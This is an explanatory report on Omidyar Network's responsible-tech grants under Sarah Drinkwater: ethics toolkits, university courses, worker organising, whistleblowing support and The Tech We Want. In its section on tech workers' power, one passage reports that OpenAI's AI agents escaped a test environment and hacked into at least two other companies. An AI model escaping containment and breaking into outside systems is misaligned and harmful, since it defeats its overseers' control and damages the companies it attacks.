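# Sarah Drinkwater and Omidyar Network's responsible technology grantmaking

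## Omidyar Network, Sarah Drinkwater and the reasoning behind the grants

Omidyar Network is a Californian philanthropic investment firm created by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam. Since 2018 one of its main causes has been responsible technology, its name for technology built and governed to spread the benefits widely and limit the harms. Sarah Drinkwater, a British former Google manager, directed part of that work from 2018 to about 2021. She argued in public essays that change in the technology industry would come largely from the people who work in it, and on that basis the firm made grants to training programmes, toolkits and worker organisations. Her colleagues pursued other approaches, including antitrust law.

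### A foundation and a company

The Omidyars set up a conventional foundation after eBay went public in 1998 but found it limiting, according to *Inside the Omidyar Network, New Thinking About a Changed World* (Inside Philanthropy, 2019). In 2004 they formed Omidyar Network as a limited liability company (LLC) so they could invest in businesses with a social purpose as well as give money away. Today the firm runs the LLC alongside a charitable foundation. The foundation makes grants to nonprofits for research, events, journalism or general running costs. The LLC buys stakes in startups and can also fund "social welfare" organisations, US nonprofits that have more freedom than charities to lobby and campaign. Omidyar Network calls this its "dual checkbook" in *How We Invest*, and reports having made more than $1.12 billion in nonprofit grants and $739 million in for-profit investments since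 it began.

All of the money comes from the Omidyars, typically as shares, which the receiving organisation then sells. The sums vary widely from year to year. Pierre Omidyar gave the firm $38.3 million in stock in 2019 and $1.2 million in 2020, according to *How Is “Omidyarism” Faring in an Age of Splashy Tech Giving?*, a 2022 article in Inside Philanthropy, and the firm paid out $46.3 million to 181 organisations in 2021. US law does not require an LLC to disclose its gifts, but since 2020 Omidyar Network has published its investments and the organisations and people that receive its grants, with amounts.

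### The 2018 review

Mike Kubzansky took charge of the firm in 2018 and began its first strategic review in ten years. He told Inside Philanthropy that the 2016 US election had been "a wake-up call" about threats to democratic institutions. The firm's leaders blamed an economy whose gains were no longer shared, and also saw people using technology to amplify grievances and spread disinformation.

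Kubzansky set out the new strategy that October in *How is Omidyar Network Evolving to Meet Today's Challenges?* For fourteen years the firm had backed companies and charities one at a time and counted the lives they improved, but he argued that each could do well while the system around it got worse. Some of the damage came from technology, through business models that turned private data into a commodity and products whose makers had not foreseen their effects. He wanted the firm to work on the "rules of the game", his term for the laws, institutions and assumptions that shape markets and technology. By 2020, as Kubzansky wrote in *Charting a Course For More Inclusive and Equitable Societies*, the firm had three areas of work (the economy, technology and pluralism), and six older programmes had become independent organisations. One of them, Luminate, later helped to pay the costs of the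 Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen. Luminate's own staff made that decision, though people sometimes credit the support to Omidyar Network.

Omidyar Network had begun to focus on technology's harms before the review ended. In 2017 Pierre Omidyar published an article in the *Washington Post* on how social media threatened democracy. By spring 2018 the firm had a Tech and Society Solutions Lab, with Paula Goldman, previously its head of impact investing, as global lead, according to the magazine Worth. In a post that spring, Omidyar Network said the Lab's remit was to ensure that technologists took broader responsibility for what their products did to society. In one of its first projects, the Lab joined six other funders in supporting independent academic research into Facebook's role in elections, using data that Facebook had agreed to share. Facebook would have no say over the results.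 The funders could not make the company act on them, but they hoped that it would and that other companies would follow.

### Drinkwater's roles

Drinkwater joined the Lab in 2018. She had worked on community and content for European startups and built a community team for Google Maps. From 2014 to 2018 she ran Campus London, Google's space for new companies, where she started networks for parents, female founders and people of colour, according to *Sarah Drinkwater*, Lewin's (2019) profile for the news site Sifted. *The Responsible Tech Movement Just Got Its Field Guide* (Tepper, 2020) reports that she moved to San Francisco in January 2020 as director of beneficial technology. Her title later became director of responsible technology, and the podcasters Gall and Riggins introduced her that way, though event organisers kept using the old one.

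Drinkwater ran only part of the firm's technology work. Anamitra Deb was managing director of Responsible Tech, and his brief included platform regulation, private messaging, business models and the use of data, according to a Consumer Reports biography. Drinkwater's team focused on what it called the responsible tech movement, through grants, some for-profit investments and community-building.

Drinkwater probably left in 2021, but the date is uncertain. *Sarah Drinkwater*, a third-party career profile, lists her as leading the Lab until 2021 and advising the software developer Protocol Labs from the same year. The last dated listing with her Omidyar title is London Tech Week's *Sarah Drinkwater*, a speaker page for June 2022. Its text matches the biography that the design conference UX London used a year earlier, so the organisers may have copied an old one. In 2023 she launched Common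 Magic, a venture fund that she runs alone from London. It invests in startups whose products depend on a community of users. By that June she had raised a third of a £10 million target, according to Tech.eu's *Moving at angel speed without the traditional VC formality*.

### Three essays

A theory of change is a funder's account of how it expects its grants to lead to the result it wants. Drinkwater never published hers as a formal document, but its parts appear in three essays. Her view of who would bring about the change shifted between the first essay and the last.

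In July 2018 the British think tank Doteveryone published Drinkwater's *We shape our technology; then technology shapes us*. She wrote that she did not believe most products began with bad intent. She put more of the blame on the narrow backgrounds of the teams that built them and on how companies earned and raised money. Startups that wanted to grow large still had to go to venture capitalists, and products funded by advertising had to chase monthly active users. She proposed teaching ethics in computer science degrees, giving product teams toolkits to look for harm before a launch, hiring people from more varied backgrounds, and searching for other business models. She also saw a large role for executives. She praised Marc Benioff of Salesforce for speaking of employees, customers and communities as well as shareholders, and the chief executive of Kairos for refusing to sell its technology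 to government because it might reinforce racial bias. She also welcomed a letter in which the asset manager BlackRock had asked companies to show a stronger social purpose.

By June 2020 employees had moved to the centre. Drinkwater (2020), in *Why we’re investing in the rise of the responsible tech worker*, wrote that those who worked in the industry would drive much of the change it needed, by speaking up, pushing back and building better products. She listed five things they lacked:

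- accessible education, at university or later;
- practical tools for bringing responsibility into existing work processes;
- mechanisms to push back, such as help with organising;
- new models and narratives, for instance "time well spent" as a measure of a product's success;
- spaces and infrastructure where like-minded people could meet.

The third item, help with organising, has no counterpart in the 2018 essay. It is useful mainly when an employer disagrees with its workers. The other four mostly help people do their jobs more thoughtfully, and a sympathetic employer might pay for them itself.

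Drinkwater wrote the last of the three, *Our year in responsible tech*, at the start of 2021 with Aniyia Williams, a principal on her team. Its tone was harder than that of the earlier pieces. Drinkwater and Williams told readers not to expect executives to regulate themselves, "because they have no incentive to do so". Chief executives, they argued, answered to shareholders who wanted profit. They put their hope in new founders and in tech workers, "from engineers to cafeteria staff". They saw the early stages of a massive labour movement, whose members too often met with retaliation. The movement, they wrote, needed both "aspirational" work, imagining together what people wanted from technology, and "adversarial" work, pushing back against what they did not want.

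So in two and a half years Drinkwater stopped presenting well-meaning executives as a main agent of change and began to include conflict. Her diagnosis changed much less, since she had blamed business models from the start. Williams may account for some of the difference. She had co-founded Zebras Unite, a group for founders who reject the usual venture-capital path, and she joined the firm after it had given the group a grant. Events probably account for more. In July 2020 Drinkwater told Tepper that she struggled to name a single dominant technology company that had done a great job, and that she was excited by the interest in worker power, the ability of employees and contractors to influence what their employer does. Drinkwater and Williams dated the funding of "the responsible tech worker" back to 2018, which slightly overstates the continuity. The 2018 essay mentions students, product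 teams and employees, but mostly as people to educate and equip.

### The argument in three steps

Together, the later essays argue roughly that executives will not voluntarily restrain a profitable product because they answer to shareholders, but that their companies depend on skilled staff, who can make demands because they are hard to replace. On this argument, staff with training, allies and some protection will use that position to change what the industry treats as normal.

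Taken literally, the first step is too strong. Drinkwater and Williams themselves wrote that unethical conduct brings "reputation, regulatory, and talent risk", all of which cost shareholders money, so executives do have some reason to avoid it. In 2018 the firm had already pointed to the market's reaction to Facebook's troubles as a sign that harm could reduce profits. The theory needs only the weaker claim that executives will seldom give up profitable conduct until somebody makes it expensive, which workers could still do. The corporate rules that put shareholders first can also be changed, and other staff at Omidyar Network were trying to change them. When the firm bought shares in the AI company Anthropic in 2024, after Drinkwater's time, Omidyar Network (2024) cited a trust that oversees some of the board seats as a buffer against investors.

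The evidence for the second step is thin. Drinkwater told Tepper that talent risk was "a very real way of getting into this conversation" with companies, and she and Williams reported that experienced employees and young graduates were turning away from the largest firms. They gave no figures for resignations or refused offers, and no example of a company that changed a product to keep its staff. The claim is plausible for a senior engineer whom competitors would readily hire. It is much less plausible for a contract content moderator or a cafeteria worker, whom the essays also count as tech workers and whom a company can replace at little cost. Their power would have to come from organising in large numbers rather than from being scarce. Even engineers have less leverage when companies are laying people off. Resigning also has a drawback, because when the staff who object most strongly leave,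 the company keeps those who object less.

The third step matters most because the grants act on it directly. *In an Era of Tech Regret, Donors Want to Give Computer Science a Conscience*, an Inside Philanthropy article from May 2019, was already doubtful about it. The article discussed a university ethics programme that Omidyar Network had incubated and three other funders supported. It judged the programme sensible but called it "a gentle inoculation", and observed that business schools had taught ethics for years without stopping corporate abuses. On this view, the problem was how much power the companies had, and better-educated engineers would not change that.

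The criticism is fair of the training and the toolkits, but less fair of the later organising grants, which were aimed at power inside the company. It also shows a tension between the first and third steps. If executives follow profit, a new norm among the staff will change a product only where ignoring the staff costs more than the harmful feature earns. The more strongly executives follow profit, the more pressure the third step requires from staff, and workshops create very little of that pressure.

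Drinkwater did not expect workers to manage alone. In the 2020 essay she listed support for them alongside the firm's efforts to hold executives and governments accountable and to promote competition, and she told Tepper that the largest companies needed clear regulation. This makes the theory more believable but harder to check. If a platform improves after a lawsuit, a new law and a staff protest, it is hard to tell how much the protest contributed, and the essays set no measure of success that would help. When Tepper asked what success would look like for the firm's newest toolkit, Drinkwater said she wanted engineers and product managers who had never thought about these issues to start asking questions. A funder can find out whether they have, but asking questions is still several steps away from making a product safer.

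### The source of the money

Another objection concerns the source of the money. The May 2019 article described technology billionaires spending part of their wealth to fix problems in the system that had made them rich, and its author wondered whether such donors would support anything that reduced the industry's power. Few in philanthropy were then backing antitrust action or bans on particular technologies. Omidyar Network later funded antitrust work, which partly answers this objection but raises another. In 2025 the Washington Examiner's *This billionaire could gain from the ‘anti-monopoly’ summit he’s sponsoring* pointed out that Pierre Omidyar had held 23 million eBay shares in 2020 and stood to gain from enforcement against Amazon, an eBay competitor. A spokeswoman replied that the firm had spent years advocating free and fair markets for consumers and all businesses.

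The conflict of interest over Amazon is real, whatever anyone's motives. It applies less to Drinkwater's grants, since a better-organised technology workforce could make demands of eBay as easily as of its rivals. The worry about mildness fits her grants better, particularly the early ones. Kubzansky has said that Pierre Omidyar takes no part in day-to-day decisions about grants, but Omidyar sits on the board and engaged with the 2018 review, from which the priorities came.

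None of the three essays mentions eBay. The closest they come to a reply is a passage in which Drinkwater and Williams admitted that the firm was still working out its role in the movement and wrote, "We aren't here to own, we're here to listen, empower, and contribute." They added that the most marginalised people in their communities were critical to developing effective solutions. This promise about behaviour addresses the fear that a rich funder will take over a movement, but not the problem of dependence on its money. A worker organisation that lives on grants can set its own agenda and still lose its budget when the funder's strategy changes, and Omidyar Network had just changed its own strategy substantially in a single year, 2018. The published list of grants is the more useful safeguard because it lets outsiders see whom the firm funded and how much it gave.

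## Grants for tech workers: training, toolkits, organising and whistleblowing

Omidyar Network's support for tech workers ranged from free discussion cards to money for people whose employers had punished them for organising. The mildest projects have the most records, but these are mainly counts of users, classes and students. The more confrontational projects addressed power inside companies more directly, but there is less evidence of what they achieved.

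### Two ethics toolkits

In August 2018 Omidyar Network published the Ethical Operating System, or Ethical OS, a free guide developed with the Institute for the Future, a Californian forecasting nonprofit. Paula Goldman's Tech and Society Solutions Lab ran the project, and Drinkwater later took charge of the second version. At the launch, the firm said that nearly 20 companies, schools and startups were already trying the guide, including Mozilla and the startup programme Techstars. The guide had three parts: 14 scenarios about the long-term effects of technology, a checklist covering eight "risk zones", and seven strategies for avoiding future harm.

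One of the risk zones is algorithmic bias, which Cooke (2020) described for computer system auditors in *IS Audit Basics*. A team building software that approves loans, for example, would start with a scenario in which a social network buys a bank and sets mortgage rates using what it knows about customers' friends, movements and moods. The team would discuss whether its own product could lead to something similar, then work through the checklist. Are there gaps or historical biases in the data? Who is developing the algorithm, and how diverse is that group? Can the people it affects see how it works, and what can they do if they think it has treated them unfairly? The question about data matters a great deal for loan software because a model trained on past lending decisions may repeat past discrimination.

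Cooke advised teams to write the most relevant questions into their product requirements. Engineers would then have to build in a right of appeal for rejected applicants, for example. The longer-term strategies come last and include an ethics course for new technical staff, bounties for outsiders who find ethical flaws, and a "data Hippocratic oath". Cooke liked these ideas but sympathised with any auditor who hesitated to propose the oath to a chief information officer.

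The guide is most likely to change a product when one of its questions becomes a requirement, but it gives nobody the authority to insist on that. If an appeals process costs money or slows down lending, a manager can remove it.

The second version, Ethical Explorer, came out in July 2020. Drinkwater's team rebuilt the guide with the design company Artefact, mainly for staff at startups and small and mid-sized companies. It became a pack of eight risk cards, a blank card for a team's own concerns, stickers and a field guide. According to the design magazine Cool Hunting, the main question for algorithmic bias is now "How will we promote fairness?" Each card also has three types of question, which Artefact's *The Ethical Explorer Pack* says help teams see where they stand, anticipate risks and lead the way. The field guide suggests five activities and ways to win support inside the company.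 In *Introducing the Ethical Explorer Pack*, Drinkwater (2020) acknowledged that some workplaces did not welcome open discussion of product decisions and that leading such a discussion could be intimidating.

Omidyar Network had offered Ethical OS to product managers and engineers from the start, although *Ethics in tech*, an article on the careers site Welcome to the Jungle, called it a guide for chief executives. The change of audience was therefore smaller than it sounds. The new pack had a different format and paid more attention to persuading colleagues. The software consultancy Thoughtworks recommended it for trial in *Ethical Explorer* (2021).

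### Do toolkits change decisions?

Researchers know little about whether responsible AI tools work. In *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) reviewed 37 publications about 27 tools. Most evaluators had tested whether people found a tool easy to use, often with small groups in a laboratory. Only four publications dealt directly with effectiveness, which Berman and colleagues define as a causal link between using the tool and getting the intended result. They point out that a tool can be easy to use and still change nothing about the product, and that it may even need to be inconvenient if its purpose is to interrupt a team's normal way of working.

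More recent work has similar limits. In *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition* (2026), designers and researchers who tried a new set of cards said the cards made them "slow down" and helped start conversations about ethics with colleagues. These comments are good evidence that cards can prompt reflection, but they do not show whether a team went on to build something different.

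Drinkwater had asked for reflection, since she measured success by whether people new to these issues started asking questions. She told Tepper that responsible technology was "a muscle that you build with practice" and that no single conversation had to reach a conclusion. This is reasonable for a free introductory tool, but it relies on someone in the room having the power to act on the answers.

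*Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2022) reviewed 27 AI ethics toolkits and found that most presented ethics as technical work for individuals, with almost no advice on dealing with managers or organising with colleagues. The sample included a similar kit from Doteveryone, the think tank that published Drinkwater's 2018 essay, but neither of Omidyar Network's two toolkits. One of those, Ethical Explorer, does slightly better than most because it covers how to win support, although persuasion works only on managers who are willing to listen. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, a 2025 survey of software practitioners, only 61% of respondents who saw ethical issues in their own software felt that their opinions on these issues were valued, and about a quarter said they could rarely or never intervene.

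The whole approach also faces an objection. The researcher Emanuel Moss told Welcome to the Jungle that the industry was making individuals responsible for ethics, when top executives were accountable for their companies. But the same article cited a survey in which 78% of tech workers said they would like practical resources for thinking about the impact of their products. These points are compatible, since designers may find the cards useful and employers may also find it convenient to have designers, rather than the board, worry about addiction.

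### University courses

Omidyar Network launched the Responsible Computer Science Challenge, which Inside Philanthropy called "a gentle inoculation", in October 2018 with Mozilla, Schmidt Futures and Craig Newmark Philanthropies. They wanted universities to teach ethics within ordinary computing courses instead of in a separate class. In the first stage, they awarded $2.47 million to 17 projects at US institutions, with up to $150,000 for each to develop and test its ideas. A second stage offered up to $200,000 to spread the most promising ones. The prizes totalled $3.5 million between 2018 and 2021, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Responsible Computing Challenge*.

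The winners tried different methods. Georgia Tech used role-playing games about how facial recognition or self-driving cars might affect a community. The University of Maryland, Baltimore County had "red teams" search students' projects for possible harm to society. Harvard paired computer scientists with philosophers, who wrote ethics material for courses throughout the degree.

When the winners met after four years to compare results, Mozilla Foundation reported that they had created more than 100 classes for over 15,000 students. The totals are rough, since Mozilla credited the University of California, Berkeley, alone with reaching 20,000 in the same report. Some changes look lasting. Northeastern University made two permanent hires to continue the teaching, and Haverford College added a required course. The Challenge has also continued, first in Kenya and India and then with a US round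 for 2026 that Mozilla runs with the Mellon Foundation.

These figures measure how much the universities taught and roughly how many students heard it, but not whether any graduate later objected to a harmful feature at work, or whether anyone listened. The most informative result is from the Baltimore County team, who studied their own first-year students. The students readily saw how technology could put people at risk because of their race or gender, but they struggled to work out who was responsible and what to do about it. That is a serious gap for a programme meant to change the industry through its future staff, because recognising harm is the easier part of the job.

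Omidyar Network also funded training for people already in the industry. It supported Logic School, which taught tech workers about creative protest, and a Stanford course on technology, ethics and public policy.

### The Trust and Safety Professional Association

Trust and safety staff decide what users may post online and deal with fraud and abuse. They include lawyers, engineers and contract content moderators, and Drinkwater thought their work was undervalued. In 2020 Omidyar Network helped launch the Trust and Safety Professional Association, their first independent membership body, to develop common standards and advocate for the profession.

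Only individuals can join the association, though Facebook, Google and Twitter supported it and encouraged their employees to take part. Omidyar Network directed its grant towards involving smaller companies, presumably so that the big platforms would not dominate. Individual membership puts contract moderators in the same organisation as senior lawyers, and it partly protects the association's independence. The platforms still have influence, because an association that depends on their support has good reason not to campaign against them.

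The association has run an annual conference, TrustCon, since 2022. It can help moderators learn the job, find peers and argue for better standards, but it is not a union and does not negotiate pay or defend dismissed members.

### Coworker and its Solidarity Fund

Coworker is a US nonprofit that helps employees organise within one company or across several. Omidyar Network began funding it in 2018, according to *The Tech Worker Labor Movement* (2021), the firm's slides by Drinkwater and her colleague Aniyia Williams for a March 2021 event. That was two years before Drinkwater's essay on tech workers set out the reasons for funding organising.

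In 2020 Omidyar Network helped Coworker launch its Solidarity Fund for employees and independent contractors who had suffered retaliation for organising at work. Drinkwater and Aniyia Williams called it the first mutual aid fund of its kind. The reasoning is that someone who may lose a salary for signing a petition is more likely to sign if other people will help with the rent.

The fund can help a dismissed organiser through a difficult few months, but an employer that retaliates still gets what it wanted, an office without that organiser. Staff on temporary visas also risk having to leave the country if they lose their jobs, which money cannot prevent.

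### Ifeoma Ozoma's whistleblowing work

Ifeoma Ozoma had worked on public policy at Pinterest. In 2020, despite having signed a nondisclosure agreement, she spoke publicly about the racial discrimination she said she had experienced there. Omidyar Network then took her on as an adviser to help it consider how to make whistleblowing easier for tech workers.

In October 2021, Ozoma published *The Tech Worker Handbook*, a free online guide for people deciding whether to speak out. It covers the law, dealing with journalists, and digital and physical security. Wong and colleagues cite it when they discuss the support for collective action that they would like ethics toolkits to offer. Unlike the risk cards, the handbook gives workers practical help in preparing for the possibility that their employer will respond badly.

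Ozoma also campaigned for California's Silenced No More Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in the same month. Since January 2022, the act has barred employers in the state from using settlement or severance agreements to stop workers from discussing unlawful harassment or discrimination at work. An earlier law had covered mainly sexual harassment and sex discrimination, so a Black employee who had faced both racism and sexism might have been free to talk about only the sexism. Washington state passed its own act in 2022.

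The act is the most concrete change connected with anyone in this group of grantees and advisers, but it is unclear how much credit Omidyar Network can claim. Legislators and employment lawyers also worked on the bill, and Ozoma was already a well-known campaigner when she began advising the firm. The act also covers only part of what the firm hoped whistleblowers would reveal. It protects a worker who describes discrimination in the office, but not an engineer who reveals that a product is harming its users.

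### The union essay and the Bessemer vote

In January 2021 Omidyar Network publicly supported workers in two union campaigns. In *Omidyar Network applauds tech employees who are demanding a voice through unionization*, Drinkwater and Tracy Williams (2021) wrote that the firm stood "in solidarity" with the organisers. Williams directed Reimagining Capitalism, the firm's programme on the wider economy, which already funded groups that support warehouse and immigrant workers. She and Drinkwater described worker power as a counterweight to large corporations. They did not report a grant to either union.

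One campaign was at an Amazon warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama, where nearly 6,000 workers were about to vote on joining the Retail, Wholesale and Department Store Union. They rejected it that spring by 1,798 votes to 738. The National Labor Relations Board, which oversees US union elections, found that Amazon had interfered, and it ordered a new vote. The 2022 count was 993 to 875 against the union, with more than 400 ballots disputed. The warehouse still had no recognised union in November 2024, when a judge at the board ordered a third election and Amazon said it would appeal. Amazon workers at the JFK8 warehouse in New York did win recognition.

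The other was the Alphabet Workers Union at Google's parent company, which several hundred employees had founded that month with help from the Communications Workers of America. It is still a minority union, so staff can join and pay dues, but it cannot negotiate a contract for the whole workforce. It has had some success among Google's subcontractors. In 2023 a group in Texas who worked on YouTube Music voted 41 to 0 to join, but they lost their jobs the next year when the contract with Google ended.

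The essay gave most emphasis to the Google campaign, which best suited the firm's interest in responsible technology. Drinkwater and Tracy Williams wrote that Google's staff were challenging the priority given to profit rather than asking for higher pay. Workers at Amazon's Bessemer warehouse were complaining about working conditions, which a union could have improved without changing how Amazon used customer data.

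### Do workers drive change?

The best evidence that tech workers can change company decisions predates most of these grants. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to supply AI to the US military, and several resigned. That June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, according to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026). Ethical OS appeared two months later. The result supports Drinkwater's view that companies depend on skilled staff. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) also supports it, arguing that a shortage of AI talent gives these employees bargaining power.

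Workers have found such victories harder to repeat. Hundreds have protested against Google's 2021 cloud contract with the Israeli government, but the company has not withdrawn. In *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, Abdalla (2025) collected 153 actions by Google and Microsoft workers reported in US newspapers and found that they peaked in the late 2010s. He acknowledges that newspapers may have lost interest, but he also describes companies adapting by retaliating more and by signing contracts with clauses that prevent them from cancelling under pressure from staff.

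For *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025), Sum, Konvicka and colleagues interviewed 44 US organisers from 28 workplaces, including engineers, customer support staff, and a few logistics and gig workers. Many wanted a say over what their companies built, and one data worker was horrified that the data they had labelled might have helped to train weapons. Most campaigns, however, put pay and job security first. Some won better severance terms, and a group of gig workers got their suspended accounts back after a public campaign.

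Their accounts weaken the idea that tech workers are powerful because they are hard to replace. Several organisers were unemployed, some for more than a year, and layoffs had frightened their colleagues into silence. One union dissolved after the company offered every employee a payment to leave and most accepted. Other unions ended when a new owner bought the business and treated the staff as new hires. Drinkwater and Aniyia Williams had hoped to find better employers among startups, but at one startup, investors withdrew their money after the union campaign became public, and managers warned that a vote for the union could put the company out of business.

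Sum and colleagues recruited people who already saw themselves as organisers, so the study cannot show how common success or failure is. Three of the four researchers had been heavily involved in union campaigns. That may have made them sympathetic to the movement, which makes the many defeats they report somewhat more credible. They did not try to measure the effect of any funder, and the interviews are not evidence for or against particular grants.

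AI companies are a more favourable test because their researchers are among the scarcest workers in the industry. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of these companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier" (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). Within days, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) put the number of signatories at 1,324. They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

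The letter shows that many AI workers will put their names to a public warning about their own industry. It was not a revolt against management, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed it. OpenAI replied that it hoped to contribute to the work, in a statement reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. This support does not fit well with Drinkwater's prediction that change would not come from executives. It is consistent with the more cautious version of her argument, that a company will seldom give up an advantage by itself, because the limits the executives supported would also apply to their competitors.

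The signatories did not demand that any employer stop a project, so the letter cannot show what would happen if staff and management disagreed. There is also no evidence linking the letter to Omidyar Network's grants. A more immediate influence was probably the news, a week earlier, that OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. OpenAI paused its model training that month, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the security breach had forced it to, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

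## The Tech We Want: grants for alternative companies and communities

Omidyar Network wanted to fund examples of better products and companies, as well as the whistleblowing and union campaigns that help workers resist bad practice. Drinkwater and Aniyia Williams had called for this "aspirational" work alongside the adversarial kind, and it became the main focus of The Tech We Want. Drinkwater helped start the project as a pair of online conversations in 2021, and Williams led the $8 million initiative that followed.

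### No shared idea of "ethical tech"

In their essay at the start of 2021, Drinkwater and Williams wrote that they had learned in 2020 that "ethical tech" meant different things to different people. They saw this as a practical problem, because people who wanted the industry to change had no shared identity to rally around, struggled to find one another and did not use the same language.

They said a vision and a narrative were missing. In *Responsible technology and ethical venture capital*, Drinkwater also discussed storytelling with Gall and Riggins as a way to make the industry more accountable and give people back some sense of agency. But some of the disagreement was probably about interests, and a better story would not resolve it. A founder looking for patient investors and a contractor looking for a union can both want "ethical tech" and still have opposing interests when the contractor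 works for the founder.

### The first grants

The early grants went to organisations with quite different ideas of what needed fixing. When the pandemic began, Omidyar Network funded Mobius to bring technology leaders together to work out what they could do collectively. Aden Van Noppen, who had advised the US chief technology officer in the Obama White House, co-directs Mobius. It offers its members financial, intellectual and, unusually for this field, spiritual support.

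New_Public, formerly Civic Signals, works on online spaces where people can meet and talk without the usual hostility. Its directors were Talia Stroud and Eli Pariser, who coined the term "filter bubble" for the way personalised feeds narrow what people see. At the start of 2021 it held a festival where activists, technologists, artists and urban planners discussed what a healthy digital public space would look like.

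Project Include is closer to conventional workplace reform. The nonprofit, led by the former technology executive Ellen Pao, collects data on startups and recommends ways to make them fairer. Omidyar Network paid it to study how the move to remote work had affected harassment. Omidyar Network later wrote in its partner profiles that the group's reports "are changing work culture", but gave no example of a company that had changed.

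The Organization for Ethical Source tries to change the terms on which programmers give away their work. An ordinary open-source licence lets anyone use, alter and share software for any purpose. A programmer who publishes an image-recognition tool under such a licence cannot use the licence to stop a government from tracking dissidents with it. The organisation's founder, Coraline Ada Ehmke, wrote the Hippocratic License, which adds ethical conditions. Users who break the conditions lose permission to use the code, and its author can sue them for copyright infringement.

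This gives individual programmers a new power, but it is hard to use. The author has to discover the misuse, which may be happening inside a company or a secret agency, and then pay for a lawsuit. A cautious company can also avoid the issue by choosing other software. Many open-source developers object on principle, because the standard definition of open source rules out restrictions on what people use a program for. Ehmke has had wider success with the Contributor Covenant, a code of conduct that governs how contributors to open-source projects treat each other but doesn't restrict how people use the software. Omidyar Network's profile calls it the most popular of its kind.

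### Zebras Unite and the cooperative model

Zebras Unite addresses the way startups raise money, a problem Drinkwater had been writing about since 2018. A venture capital fund buys shares in many young companies, expects most of them to fail and relies on a few to become enormous. The fund normally expects founders to aim for an "exit", either a sale to a larger company or a stock market listing, because that is how it gets paid. Even a useful business disappoints such an investor if it earns a steady profit but stays the same size.

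In March 2017 Jennifer Brandel, Mara Zepeda, Astrid Scholz and Aniyia Williams published a manifesto against this model, and Nonprofit Quarterly later quoted it at length. Investors call a startup worth more than $1 billion a unicorn. The four founders chose the zebra instead because zebras are real, are both black and white (profitable and good for society) and protect one another in groups. *Startups shouldn’t try to be unicorns, they should be zebras*, the version published in Quartz, argued that such companies would not appear by accident and that somebody had to build the infrastructure to support them.

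By 2019 they had a network of 4,000 people. That year, according to ImpactAlpha's *Zebras dazzle as unicorns falter*, an undisclosed sum from Omidyar Network let them turn a grassroots team into a proper organisation. Omidyar Network also supported a survey of what zebra companies were like and what finance they needed.

Zebras Unite then organised itself as a cooperative, a business that its members own and run. In most startups, votes go with shares, so whoever puts in the most money can end up in control. Under the structure described in Zebras Unite's *What is a cooperative?*, each ordinary member buys one share and gets one vote. The founders, a related nonprofit and institutional partners such as foundations have their own classes of share, each with at least one seat on the board. The nonprofit also holds a "golden share", which lets it veto certain decisions to protect the social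 mission. Outside investors can earn a return on terms agreed in advance but cannot vote.

Zebras Unite divides its profits in a similar way. Its *Member Orientation* slides, from about the end of 2021, allot 75% to ordinary members, 10% to the four founders, 10% to the institutional partners and 5% to the nonprofit. Each member's share depends on their contributions to the cooperative, such as recruiting someone or bringing in a grant. The members were still working out how to score these contributions, and the staff admitted that this was taking longer than expected.

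The structure prevents any investor from buying control, as its designers intended. It is not purely democratic, because four founders have guaranteed places on the board however many members join. It also makes raising money harder, since many investors want a vote in return for the risk they take. The cooperative planned a first-year budget of $675,000 and expected three-quarters of its 2021 revenue to come from consulting and 15% from membership dues. According to Zebras Unite's *Our Vision*, almost thirty founding organisations had contributed in-kind help worth nearly $750,000, more than the entire planned budget.

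By 2022 the network had more than 10,000 online followers and over 30 chapters, but only a little over 200 people or companies had become member-owners. The idea has spread further than the cooperative. Zebras Unite reports that the Japanese government has included zebra companies in national economic policy, which would matter more than the membership figures if it leads to funding.

### Williams's connection to Zebras Unite

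Omidyar Network made its grant to Zebras Unite, Williams's own organisation, before she joined the firm, as she and Drinkwater disclosed in a footnote to the 2021 essay. Williams still sat on the Zebras Unite board.

As a founder, Williams also belonged to a class of shareholders with a board seat and a claim on any profits, although a cooperative of this size was unlikely to make large ones. In 2022 the programme she led appointed 15 advisers and partners, two of whom ran organisations she had helped to found. They were Zepeda of Zebras Unite and Kelly Burton of the Black Innovation Alliance, a coalition of groups that support Black entrepreneurs. Omidyar Network did not mention either connection in its announcement. This is not evidence of favouritism, since few people work on alternatives to venture capital and most of them know each other, but a second footnote could easily have disclosed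 the connections.

### From two conversations to an $8 million initiative

Drinkwater and Williams held the first Tech We Want conversation on 9 February 2021, with Ifeoma Ozoma on whistleblowing. The second, on 16 March, was about the tech labour movement, and speakers included the writer Ben Tarnoff and the former Google engineer Liz Fong-Jones. In *The Tech We Want*, the Omidyar Network page that advertised the series, the hosts said people needed to meet because many tech workers knew that their products caused harm but did not know what to do about it. They also said the protests of 2020 had lacked planning and coordination, and so had produced "short-term visibility and gains that are easily lost".

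Both conversations were therefore about resistance, but the programme that took their name mostly supported alternatives. On 7 September 2022 Omidyar Network (2022) announced The Tech We Want, a four-year, $8 million portfolio to support technologists and investors pursuing "healthy alternatives to the dominant tech culture". Williams led it, and the announcement does not name Drinkwater. Williams contrasted the existing system of fast capital and exponential growth with one of patient capital, shared ownership and a sense of "enough".

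Sources disagree about how long the initiative was supposed to last. Omidyar Network gave a figure of four years, which would end in 2026 if counted from the announcement. Intention 2 Impact, the consultancy that evaluated the initiative, dates the spending from 2021 to 2024 and calls it a three-year initiative costing over $8 million. The firm may have counted calendar years from the first conversations, which would make 2021 to 2024 four years. Either way, the programme spent between $2 million and $3 million a year. For comparison, Omidyar Network's foundation gave away $38.1 million in 2024, according to Grantable's profile *Omidyar Network Fund Inc*, which draws on the foundation's tax return.

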